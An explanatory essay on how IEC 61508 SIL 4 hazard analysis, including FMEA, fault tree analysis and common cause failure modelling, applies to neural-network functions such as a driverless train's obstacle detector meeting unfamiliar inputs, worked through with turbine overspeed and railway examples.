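# Applying IEC 61508 SIL 4 hazard analysis to learned functions that meet unfamiliar inputs

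## What does SIL 4 demand, and what is a learned function?

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. These systems detect a dangerous condition and act on it. Examples include an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant and the equipment that stops a train short of danger. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Committees in the railway, process, machinery, nuclear and car industries have since based their own standards on it. Engineers grade the functions of these safety systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding.

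The industry developed IEC 61508 to set conditions under which people could entrust safety to software. According to *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen's (2026) lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays before the 1980s. Many engineers doubted that programmable controllers should replace them, because software was less transparent than wiring and a fault in it could lie hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it.

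That objection has returned with neural networks, and it is now harder to answer. Programmers write a conventional program to a specification, but a neural network is trained on examples, and nobody can in general say how wrong it will be on an input unlike them. This makes hazard analysis difficult because its two main methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA), rely on a list of the ways each part can fail.

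### From a hazard to a required level

An analysis under IEC 61508 begins with the equipment under control, which is the machine, plant or vehicle that can do harm, considered without its safety systems. The standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that may result in harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the rotating drum is a hazard, the door opening while the drum turns is the hazardous event, and the outcome ranges from a wet floor to crushed fingers. A hazardous event causes injury only if somebody is exposed to it and fails to get away.

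A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. Hazard analysis identifies what the function must do, which here is to cut power to the motor and apply the brake when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, so that the blade stops within one second. The function's required reliability, or integrity, is then set by risk assessment. The function needs more integrity if its failure could sever the operator's hand than if it would cause a bruise, and more if staff lift the cover many times a day than if they lift it less than once a month. The guide assigns this function SIL 2. The function includes everything between the lifted cover and the stopped blade, namely the interlock switch,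 circuit, contactors, motor and brake.

When analysts have the frequencies, they can assign a level by dividing how often the hazardous event would occur without the safety function by how often it can be tolerated. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank in which the pressure would exceed its design limit about once in 5 years, when the owner can tolerate that only once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction is (1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000. If a single safety function has to supply all of it, that function may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 range. The designers could instead combine a SIL 2 function that fails at most once in 100 demands with another safeguard that fails at most once in 20, provided that no single fault disables both. If the owner could tolerate the excess pressure only once in 100,000 years, the required reduction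 would be 20,000, and a single function acting alone would need SIL 4.

The tolerable frequency is an input to the calculation. IEC defines tolerable risk based on society's current values. It does not assign a SIL to any particular function or prescribe a single method for determining a function's SIL.

### The four levels

IEC 61508 measures failure in one of two ways, depending on how often a function has to act. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, it uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For a function that has to act more often, or that works continuously as part of normal operation, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). The last column below converts the upper PFH limit into years.

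| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH | Mean time between dangerous failures at the upper PFH limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |

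The SIL 4 ceiling of one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours is equivalent to one in roughly 11,400 years. No installation runs for that long, but a thousand trains in service around the clock, each with a function exactly at the ceiling, would together have one dangerous failure about every 11 years. The limit for low-demand mode is roughly consistent with this, since a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 lets the hazardous event through once in 10,000 years.

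The lower end of the SIL 4 range limits what anybody may claim. IEC set the lower limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ at what it thought designers could achieve for relatively complex systems, while allowing that simpler ones might do better. Lundteigen advises engineers whose analysis calls for a PFD below 10⁻⁵ to redesign, because the target is unrealistic.

The standard also sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which a subsystem must meet however good its calculated result is. This tolerance is the number of dangerous faults the subsystem can suffer and still do its job, and at SIL 4 both permitted routes require it to be at least one. On the route that Lundteigen explains at most length, a subsystem of identical programmable devices must survive one fault if more than 99 per cent of each device's failures are either safe or promptly detected, and two faults if that share is between 90 and 99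 per cent. These rules, which she compares to brake pads, limit the damage when engineers use optimistic failure rates and so calculate an optimistic result.

Railway signalling is the standard example of SIL 4 in practice. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and brakes the train if the driver does not. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022) defines the core hazard as a train exceeding the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS. Faudou's safety case for the openETCS project covers a development process intended to achieve SIL 4 for the on-board software under the European railway standards.

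Elsewhere SIL 4 is rare, and some industries exclude it because they consider such a function unrealistic to build and operate. A process plant can usually avoid needing it, because designers can divide the risk reduction among a shutdown function, a mechanical relief valve and a second shutdown function of another type, so that none of them has to reach SIL 4 alone. ABB, for instance, developed one of its safety controllers mainly for process plants and permits the controller's programming languages in functions up to SIL 3. A railway has few other systems that can share the risk reduction. If the signalling clears a train into an occupied section, little else can prevent a collision.

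A SIL is a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one, according to IEC text reproduced in *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* by the equipment maker Omron. Common phrases such as "SIL 4 computer" and "SIL 3 sensor" are therefore misleading. A component can instead have a claim limit, which Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains is the highest SIL that anyone may claim for a function that uses the component. A function made entirely of parts suitable for SIL 4 can still miss SIL 4, and Omron gives the example of an incorrectly installed part.

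If a camera, a neural network that interprets its pictures and a braking system must all work for a train to stop, their combined rate of dangerous failures must stay below the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. An equal split leaves the network about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 treats two kinds of dangerous equipment failure differently. One kind, random hardware failure, comes from physical degradation, as when a relay contact welds shut or a capacitor dries out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail this way, but in a large population of similar parts, these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate from field data and use in calculations.

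A systematic failure follows from a cause such as a mistake in specification, design, installation or use. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Ron Bell, who once chaired the IEC working group on functional safety, similarly distinguishes wear, which causes failures at random times, from errors people make when they specify and design a system. According to an ISO technical report reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a systematic failure occurs with a probability equal to 1 when certain conditions are met. For example, if a programmer enters the wrong braking constant for steep wet gradients in a train protection program, the program will work for years on level track and then fail every time a train meets such a gradient. Swapping in an identical spare fixes a worn-out relay but leaves the braking constant wrong. Software does not wear out, so all of its own faults are systematic.

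According to IEC 61508, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The standard therefore prescribes techniques whose rigour rises with the SIL, rather than a failure rate. For software, these include certified tools and programming languages that exclude error-prone constructions. From SIL 3 upwards, the standard also strongly recommends automatic checking of the source code. For hardware, designers must document each development step at every SIL, and the required effectiveness of this measure rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. A developer who has met all the standard's requirements may claim that the function achieves its target failure measure.

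The figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore depends on both a calculation and a judgement. Engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures, and they judge that the contribution of systematic failures is negligible. That judgement is based on decades of industrial experience with programs that people wrote, reviewed and could read.

### Functions fitted to examples

A learned function is an input-output mapping whose behaviour developers set by fitting parameters to data. Here it will usually be a neural network that they train once and then leave unchanged in service. Training solves, approximately, the following problem:

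θ* = arg min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The developers have n examples, each with an input xᵢ, such as a picture, and the correct output yᵢ, such as the label "person on the track". The network f computes an output from an input and its parameters θ, of which there may be millions or billions. The loss L grows with the error on one example. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all n examples as small as it can, and θ* is the resulting setting.

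This procedure differs from ordinary programming in ways that matter for safety. It minimises average error across the training examples. In a set of a million pictures, each picture carries a millionth of the weight, so a network can get a rare and deadly case wrong with almost no effect on its score, unless the developers have given that case more weight. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that training rarely reaches zero loss, and that even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about new pictures after deployment. The formula also contains no explicit rule for recognising a person. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, describes inducing a function's behaviour from observation and says that the performance of the result is difficult to guarantee. Railway guidance from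 iESM says that safety integrity depends fundamentally on somebody first defining the correct safety requirements, whereas for a learned function the examples supply much of that definition.

The training distribution is the pattern of inputs from which the training examples came, including which lines the camera travelled, in which seasons, with which lens, and what was on the track. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the training data represent, so accuracy measured on data like the training data is not a reliable guide to performance on it. The National Academies committee says that a learned model "cannot be trusted" on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that this coverage is hard to define. Even pictures that any person would call alike are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, and many projects train on data collected for another purpose.

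The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate. For a self-driving car, these might be dry motorways in daylight. People write the ODD in words and ranges before the system goes into service, and an operator can check most of these conditions by looking at the weather, the clock and the map.

An invented railway case shows how an input can be within the operational design domain (ODD) but unlike the training data. A driverless regional train has a forward camera, and a neural network checks each picture for obstacles so that the train can brake. The ODD is one named line, in daylight, at up to 80 km/h, in dry weather or rain, without snow or fog. The developers train the network on a million pictures from two years of running on that line, some showing people, cattle, fallen trees and cars on level crossings. On a wet morning in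 May, the wind strips the plastic sheeting from a farmer's polytunnel and wraps it around a tree that has fallen across the rails. The sheeting reflects the sky and hides the tree's outline.

Every condition in the ODD is met (line, daylight, speed and rain), but none of the million pictures resembles this one. The network may report an obstacle or clear track, and we can't predict which from its accuracy on two years of ordinary pictures.

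The same train can also leave its ODD while its inputs stay familiar. At 90 km/h on a clear afternoon it is outside the ODD, but the camera image looks much as it did at 80 km/h. An ODD specifies perhaps a dozen variables, while a two-megapixel colour image contains six million numbers, so the written conditions leave out most of what can vary in the image. The railway could exclude polytunnel sheeting, but only once somebody had thought of it. A general exclusion of "unusual objects" would not help an operator decide in the morning whether the train may run.

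If the network reports clear track when the sheeting is on the line, the error is a systematic failure, because nothing has worn out or broken. A fixed network gives the same output for the same picture, so an identical spare computer would make the same mistake. The failure is systematic even though the wind determines when the sheeting lands, and the standard provides no failure rate for it.

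## How do FMEA and fault tree analysis work, and what must be known beforehand?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with how each part of a system can fail and works up to the effects, while fault tree analysis (FTA) starts with one failure of the whole system and works down to its causes. Both have military origins. Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026) dates the first formal FMEA guideline to 1949 and the first fault tree to 1962, when Bell Telephone Laboratories studied the Minuteman missile. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and NASA then relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

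A hypothetical overspeed trip for a steam turbine illustrates how both methods work. The turbine drives a generator at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). A few times a year, the generator suddenly loses its electrical load and the steam accelerates the rotor, which can burst if it spins fast enough. The safety function must shut off the steam when the speed reaches 3,300 rpm.

Two channels do this separately. Each has a speed sensor, a programmable trip module that compares the measured speed with the limit, and a valve in the steam pipe. The valves are in series, so closing either one stops the turbine. An electric current holds each valve open against a spring, and the spring closes the valve when the current stops. Suppose the risk assessment requires SIL 4. Demands occur more than once a year, so the PFH must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

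### FMEA: from the part to the effect

An FMEA team first divides the system into parts and writes down what each part must do. It then lists each part's failure modes, which are the ways it can fail. A failure mode is different from its cause. For example, a sensor that reads too low has the same failure mode whether somebody mounted it loosely or damaged the wheel whose teeth it counts. For each mode, the team records the effect on the part's own channel, the effect on the whole system, how staff would find out, and how often it happens. Many teams also score severity and likelihood and multiply the scores to decide which problems to fix first.

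For safety devices, analysts use a variant of FMEA that classifies each failure as safe or dangerous and as detected or undetected. The table shows this classification for one channel of the trip, with invented failure rates.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on its channel | Effect on the turbine | Discovery | Failures per 10⁹ hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | Signal lost | Valve closes | Needless stop | At once | 600 |
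| Speed sensor | Reads too low | Trips late or never | None while the other channel works | Yearly test | 60 |
| Trip module | Processor or power fails | Valve closes | Needless stop | At once | 2,100 |
| Trip module | Output stuck at "run" | Valve stays open | None while the other channel works | Yearly test | 20 |
| Steam valve | Closes by itself | Steam shut off | Needless stop | At once | 1,200 |
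| Steam valve | Sticks open | Valve stays open | None while the other channel works | Yearly test | 120 |

Whether a failure is classed as safe or dangerous depends on the task. For example, a valve's failure to close is dangerous if closing is the safe action, but safe if the valve's job is to open.

Three of the rows list dangerous failures that stay hidden until the yearly test. Their rates add up to 200 failures per 10⁹ hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the channel's dangerous undetected failure rate. A single channel would therefore reach only SIL 2. The failures in the remaining rows cost money because, with two channels, they stop the turbine needlessly about once in 15 years.

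In an FMEA, engineers consider one failure at a time. In every dangerous row of the table, the other channel still works and protects the turbine. The table cannot show how often both channels will be out of action together, so engineers use a fault tree to work that out.

### FTA: from the hazardous event to its causes

The analyst first defines the top event. Lundteigen advises naming the object, its failure and the circumstances, which here gives "the overspeed trip leaves the steam on when the turbine reaches 3,300 rpm". The analyst then identifies what could directly cause this event and joins the causes with logic gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Every event in the tree is either present or absent.

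- Steam stays on at 3,300 rpm (OR)
  - Both channels fail separately (AND)
    - Channel A fails (OR): sensor A reads too low; module A stuck at "run"; valve A sticks open
    - Channel B fails (OR): sensor B reads too low; module B stuck at "run"; valve B sticks open
  - One shared cause disables both channels

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that produces the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event stops it from doing so. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a standard procedure. The analyst writes the top event in a table and repeatedly replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go in the same row, and each input of an OR gate gets its own row.

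For the trip, the first replacement gives two rows: "channel A fails, channel B fails" and "shared cause". Channel A can fail in three ways and channel B in three, so the first row expands into nine pairs, such as "sensor A reads too low, valve B sticks open". The tree therefore has ten minimal cut sets, the nine pairs and the shared cause on its own. The analyst can see that the shared cause is the weak point of the design before putting in any numbers.

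### Putting in the numbers

Let λ be the dangerous undetected rate of one channel, 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and T the time between tests, 8,760 hours. A hidden fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so each channel is out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time, or about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. The function is lost when one channel fails while the other is already out of action, which happens at a rate of λ × λT/2. Either channel can be the one that fails first, so the rate doubles:

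2 × λ × λT/2 = λ²T = (2 × 10⁻⁷)² × 8,760 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is the combined rate of the nine pairs. It is below 10⁻⁹, the lower limit of the SIL 4 range, and so better than anyone can claim under IEC 61508.

It is also misleading, because it assumes that the channels fail independently. As Jahanian sets out, the probability that A and B both occur is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Multiplying the two separate probabilities is correct only if the first failure makes the second no more likely. Lundteigen gives cases where it does: two pressure transmitters read wrongly because staff calibrated both by the same faulty procedure, and two valves freeze because both have an actuator of the same poor design that lets water in. These are common cause failures. The usual model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both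 channels at once. The shared cause then has a rate of βλ, and the total is approximately

PFH ≈ λ²T + βλ

With β at 2 per cent, βλ is 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the total is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the SIL 4 limit. The single shared event accounts for 92 per cent of that total. If β is 10 per cent instead, the total rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and the trip fails SIL 4.

Common cause failures are rare, so engineers can seldom measure β. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist from IEC 62061, the machinery standard, that converts a score out of 100 into a value. Designers earn 5 points for routing the channels' signal cables separately, 8 for using different technologies and 4 for understanding the causes and consequences of common cause failures. Applied to the trip, the checklist would give these results:

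| Checklist score | β | Shared-cause rate βλ per hour | PFH of the trip | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 to 100 | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 66 to 85 | 2% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 36 to 65 | 5% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 35 or less | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

The trip meets SIL 4 only if β stays below about 4.8 per cent. Lundteigen's worked example scores 77. Without the 10 points for running diagnostic tests at least once a minute and the 2 for having no cross-connections between channels, the score drops to 65, β rises to 5 per cent, and the trip no longer meets SIL 4. A Norwegian data handbook from 2009 proposes 5 per cent for most types of shutdown valve, which would also be too high. So even for simple hardware, a SIL 4 claim can depend on a few yes-or-no judgements about how alike two channels are.

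The failure rate λ is uncertain too. Lundteigen compares one manufacturer's figures for a pressure transmitter with the handbook value for pressure transmitters in general. The handbook value is about 50 to 60 times higher, partly because manufacturers often leave out failures caused by installation and use. If the trip's channels failed ten times as often as the table assumes, the PFH at a β of 2 per cent would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is in the SIL 3 range.

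The formula is a simplified version of the one in Lundteigen's notes, which also multiplies λ²T by (1 − β)², lowering the smaller term by 4 per cent when β is 2 per cent. It holds when λT is at most about 0.1, and here λT is 0.0018. Adding up the cut sets slightly overstates the total, because it counts twice any moment when two of them occur together. The formula also assumes identical channels with constant failure rates, a yearly test that finds every hidden fault, repairs that leave the equipment as good as new, and a module that stops the turbine whenever it detects a fault.

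The trip must meet the hardware fault tolerance rules as well as its PFH target. It can tolerate one dangerous fault. At SIL 4, that is enough for the programmable module if at least 99 per cent of its failures are safe or promptly detected, and for simple devices if at least 90 per cent are. The module has just over 99 per cent, and the sensor and the valve each have about 91, so the trip passes. The standard's other route, which relies on extensive field data, requires a subsystem to tolerate two faults at SIL 4, so the trip would need a third channel.

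### What the analysts had to know

The analysts had to know five things about how the parts behave before they began, because none of these calculations produced that knowledge.

1. A specification that states which output is correct. IEC vocabulary defines a failure as a loss of the ability to perform as required, so without a requirement nobody can say that the trip has failed. Here the requirement is to shut off the steam at 3,300 rpm.
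2. A closed list of failure modes for each part. A mode that is missing from the list enters the sum as a zero. Lundteigen's list for valves includes leaking when closed and closing too slowly, and a real FMEA of the trip would need rows for both.
3. A known effect for each mode. The analysts could call a lost sensor signal safe because they knew that the module responds by closing the valve.
4. A rate or probability for each mode, or else an argument that the mode is absent.
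5. Known dependence between the events. The analysts must either show that two events are independent or estimate how often they occur together, as β does.

IEC 61508 sets much the same conditions for what it calls type A devices. Lundteigen explains that a device is type A if its failure modes are well known, its behaviour on failure is known, and enough failure data exist. Switches and valves usually qualify, but controllers are usually type B because their complexity and software make it impossible to determine every failure mode with certainty.

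The standard thus allows some ignorance of failure modes but sets a stricter requirement in return. Because the trip module is type B, 99 per cent of its failures must be safe or detected. But checking this also requires knowledge of the failure modes, because analysts calculate the percentage from an FMEA table, which covers only the modes they have listed.

### Do the methods need the output for every input?

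If hazard analysis literally required knowing the output for every possible input, it would rule out most conventional software as well as neural networks. People sometimes cite this requirement as an objection to using neural networks in safety functions, and the National Academies committee comes close to it when it writes that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system".

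*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) analysed the shutdown program of a gas-fired boiler. Three transmitters measure the water level in the boiler drum, and two more measure the pressure, which the program uses to correct the level readings. If two of the three corrected levels are too low, the program closes the gas valves. If each reading had 16 bits, the five readings could have 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

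The researchers' tool tried none of them. It traced the program backwards from the dangerous output, "gas stays on", one function block at a time. Each block has a simple rule. For example, if a block averages two numbers and the average is too high, at least one of them must be too high, whatever the two numbers are. By chaining such rules, the tool reduced the dangerous failures to nine combinations of transmitter faults. The program came from a power plant project with more than 2,170 function blocks, too many to analyse comfortably by hand.

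In three of the nine combinations, the only fault is that the first pressure transmitter reads too high, so one bad transmitter can defeat all three level measurements. These three combinations account for nearly all of the calculated probability of failure, 1.31 × 10⁻³. That total is about three times too high because it counts the same transmitter fault once in each combination, but the error is conservative.

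What the methods need, then, is weaker than the output for every input. They need the set of possible inputs X divided into a finite number of classes,

X = X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ

that leave nothing out, and within each class the analysts must know how the function behaves. The behaviour does not have to be correct. It can be wrong in a known manner, in which case it becomes a row in the FMEA and an event in the tree. The analysts do not need the exact output either, if they have an error bound, which is a proven limit on how far the output can be from the correct one.

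The trip module needs only three classes of reading. If the reading is below 3,300 rpm, the turbine may run. If it is 3,300 rpm or more, the valve must close. The valve must also close if the reading is missing or impossible, and this third class covers anything the designers failed to foresee about the signal.

To meet this condition in conventional software, developers first define the classes in the specification. In Lundteigen's example, one requirement is that the system trip on high pressure within 500 milliseconds, and another is that it enter a predefined safe state when the pressure signal is invalid. The developers then trace each requirement through the design to a particular input on a particular card.

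Next, reviewers read the program to confirm that it treats all members of a class alike. The restrictions on programming languages make this easier. Lundteigen describes one controller whose maker forbids loops in safety functions written in structured text, a programming language for controllers. A program without loops has a limited number of paths, which a reviewer can follow from start to finish.

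Finally, testers try a few members of each class. *The Test Plan*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, says that developers working to IEC 61508 can use equivalence classes and boundary values to reduce the number of test cases. For the trip module, a tester might try 1,000, 3,299, 3,300, 3,301 and 5,000 rpm, and a disconnected sensor. An equivalence class is an assertion that the program treats all its members the same way. A pass at 5,000 rpm is evidence about 4,217 rpm only because the program contains a single comparison, speed ≥ 3,300, and both numbers go through it. If a programmer had added a special case for 4,217, these tests would miss it, but a reviewer would see it in the code.

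The specification for the driverless train's obstacle detector also defines two classes, track with an obstacle and track without. But the network's parameters contain no comparison that a reviewer could read to confirm that it treats all pictures of blocked track alike. A correct answer on a picture of a fallen tree therefore doesn't show that the network will be correct on a picture of a tree wrapped in plastic sheeting, whereas a correct answer at 5,000 rpm does show that the answer at 4,217 rpm will be correct.

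### Why software design faults have no failure rate

The trip's fault tree has no event for a mistake in the program. Suppose a programmer had typed 3,800 instead of 3,300. Both modules run the same program, so the second channel would not help, and the trip would fail every time the turbine's speed peaked between the two values. If that happened three times a year, the rate of dangerous failure would be 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 34,000 times the SIL 4 limit. If the programmer typed 3,300, the rate from this mistake is zero. To average over the two cases, engineers would need the probability that the programmer made the mistake. They cannot estimate it as they do for valves, because they have no population of identical programmers.

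exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures* gives a further reason why the standards committees left systematic failures out of the calculation: they held that a change can fix a systematic fault permanently. Once somebody has corrected the 3,800, its past record is no guide to the future.

In practice, the line between random and systematic failures is less clear. In a mailing-list post, *Systematic and random error in systems*, Morgan (2018) called the standard's definition of random hardware failure incomplete. Morgan's example is stray photons changing a bit in memory, a failure that occurs at a random time although nothing has worn out. Lundteigen points out that failure rates from the field usually include some systematic faults, because maintenance staff often repair equipment without finding the underlying cause, so the same fault recurs. She expects systematic faults to be the largest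 contributor for valves and sensors. Including these faults makes field data more realistic, but this works only where they recur often enough to be counted.

For the program, the analysts therefore use the other option in the fourth item of the list and argue that the failure mode is absent. Their evidence is the specification, the review, the tests and automatic checks of the code. It can also include mathematical proof, and IEC (2024) has published a technical specification on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. For the trip module, a proof would have to show that the output is "close the valve" for every reading that is invalid or at least 3,300 rpm.

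## What happens when an FMEA is done on a learned function?

An FMEA team can fill in some columns for a neural network as easily as for a valve, but cannot fill in others at all. The driverless train's obstacle detector shows which columns are which. Its camera takes ten pictures a second. For each picture, the network outputs "clear" or "obstacle", and for an obstacle it also outputs which track it is on. The train brakes for any obstacle on its own track. Suppose the train slows at 0.8 m/s² and, on straight track, an obstacle comes into view 500 m ahead.

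| Output failure | Effect on the train at 80 km/h | Input conditions that trigger it | How often | What would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle missed | No braking, collision at up to 80 km/h | Open list | Unknown for unfamiliar pictures | Nothing before the collision |
| Obstacle misplaced onto another track | Same as a miss | Open list | Unknown for unfamiliar pictures | Nothing before the collision |
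| Obstacle invented | Needless stop, standing passengers may fall | Open list | Staff can count the stops | Staff who find the track clear |
| Report late or absent | Collision if the delay exceeds 8.6 seconds | Slow or broken computer | Engineers can measure it | A timer |

### Outputs and their effects

The list of output failures is short, and the network's output format guarantees that it is complete. When there is an obstacle on the train's track, the network can call the track clear, place the obstacle on another track or report it too late. When there is no obstacle on the train's track, the network can fail only by reporting one there. A report that never arrives is an extreme case of a late one. The team can establish the full list without knowing the network's parameters.

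The effect of a late report depends on the train's stopping distance. At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), braking at 0.8 m/s², the train needs 22.2² ÷ (2 × 0.8) ≈ 309 m to stop. That leaves 191 m to spare, or 8.6 seconds. A report 5 seconds late does no harm, but if it is 10 seconds late, the train hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. On a curve where the obstacle comes into view at 320 m, the margin is only half a second.

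A miss in a single picture is harmless on the straight line, because the next picture follows a tenth of a second later. The train hits the obstacle only if the network misses it in about 86 pictures in a row. This would be very unlikely if the misses were independent, but all 86 pictures show the same tree under the same plastic sheeting, so whatever makes the network miss it in one picture will probably be present in the next.

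A network with a richer output needs a longer list of failure modes. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes how an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her and the software treated her as an obstacle, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds. The car braked only a fraction of a second before the impact. An FMEA with rows only for "missed" and "invented" would have left out this failure. Analysts could have added a row for "category changes from picture to picture" in advance, because the developers choose what the software may output.

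The FMEA also has conventional rows for faults in the computer that runs the network, such as a memory fault or a lost camera signal. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), this hardware suffers random failures like any other, and IEC 61508 already lists suitable fault models. Late reports are mostly a conventional failure too, because a fixed network usually does the same arithmetic on every picture. Engineers can measure how long that takes and add a timer that stops the train when a report is overdue.

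### Causes, frequency and detection

The team gets stuck on the column for input conditions. They might begin with low sun, a raindrop on the lens, a person lying between the rails and a cow half hidden by a hedge. But they can list only the conditions they think of, and they are unlikely to think of a tree wrapped in a farmer's polytunnel.

The team could end the list with a row for "any other picture". A catch-all row worked for the turbine trip because its designers had decided that the module closes the valve on any missing or impossible reading. Nobody has decided what the network does with such a picture, and it may report the obstacle or miss it. The row would complete the list of inputs, but the analysts would not know which effect to write beside it.

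The network's score on test pictures measures how often it fails on that particular mixture of pictures. If it misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 there, the team could enter 0.1 per cent as the frequency, but the figure would apply only to that mixture. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, measure reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input. Their estimate explicitly includes the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in actual use. If the profile changes, the probability can change even though the network stays the same. For the train, the team would need to know how often unfamiliar obstacles turn up on the line and how often the network misses them. They can learn little about either from a test set drawn from the same two years of running as the training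 pictures.

The detection column is no easier to fill in. A yearly test finds a stuck valve, but a network that hasn't changed will give the same answers if it is tested again on the same pictures. Service records help with only some of the failure modes. Every time the network reports an obstacle that isn't there, the train stops and the stop is logged. If the network misses an empty cardboard box, or a person who steps off the track in time, the train runs on and nobody records anything. The operator will therefore have good data on needless stops but very poor data on misses, unless somebody reviews the recordings or a separate device monitors the track.

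### What counts as a wrong output?

So far the team has assumed that everyone can tell a wrong output from a right one. They could for the turbine trip, because the specification gave a speed. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data largely replaces the specification for a learned function, so there are no individual statements to which anyone could trace a particular behaviour. Zeller calls this "specification by example" in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a presentation from Siemens.

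Training examples define the required output only for the cases they show. Suppose the wind lays the plastic sheeting flat across the rails with no tree under it. The train could drive through it without damage, or the sheeting could wrap around an axle. If no training picture shows loose sheeting, no label records whether the developers wanted the train to stop. The network reports clear track, and the FMEA team cannot say whether that is a failure, because nobody has written down what the network should report in this case.

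Engineers can write a general requirement, such as "stop for anything on the track that could cause harm". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, accept that requirements of this kind can be stated completely and traced to hazards. Turning them into rules about inputs is harder. Following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, Salay et al. suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people learn such categories partly from examples. For a safety goal to detect all pedestrians on the road, TR 5469 raises the question of how anyone could define every way a pedestrian may appear, such as in a wheelchair.

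Engineers can close part of this gap with partial specifications, as Salay and colleagues suggest. If no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet, for example, a simple check can discard some false detections. Existing standards for protective sensors go further and define detection of a person in measurable terms, such as how many pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. A railway could likewise require the detector to report any solid object more than 30 cm high in the space the train will sweep. The tree under the sheeting would then count as an obstacle even if no one had foreseen the sheeting, and testers could determine the right answer by measuring the scene.

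That would define "failure" for unfamiliar pictures, but it would not show the team what the network will output for one.

### Does existing failure analysis carry over?

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that FMEA largely works for learned functions. In their view, training introduces faults that ordinary programs do not have, for instance in the training set, the network's layout or the learning algorithm. But these faults can only raise the network's error rate, where an error is an incorrect output for some input, and most failures of conventional software are also incorrect outputs. Salay and colleagues concluded that failure analysis is no different for a learned component than for a programmed one, and that the standard's existing recommendations apply.

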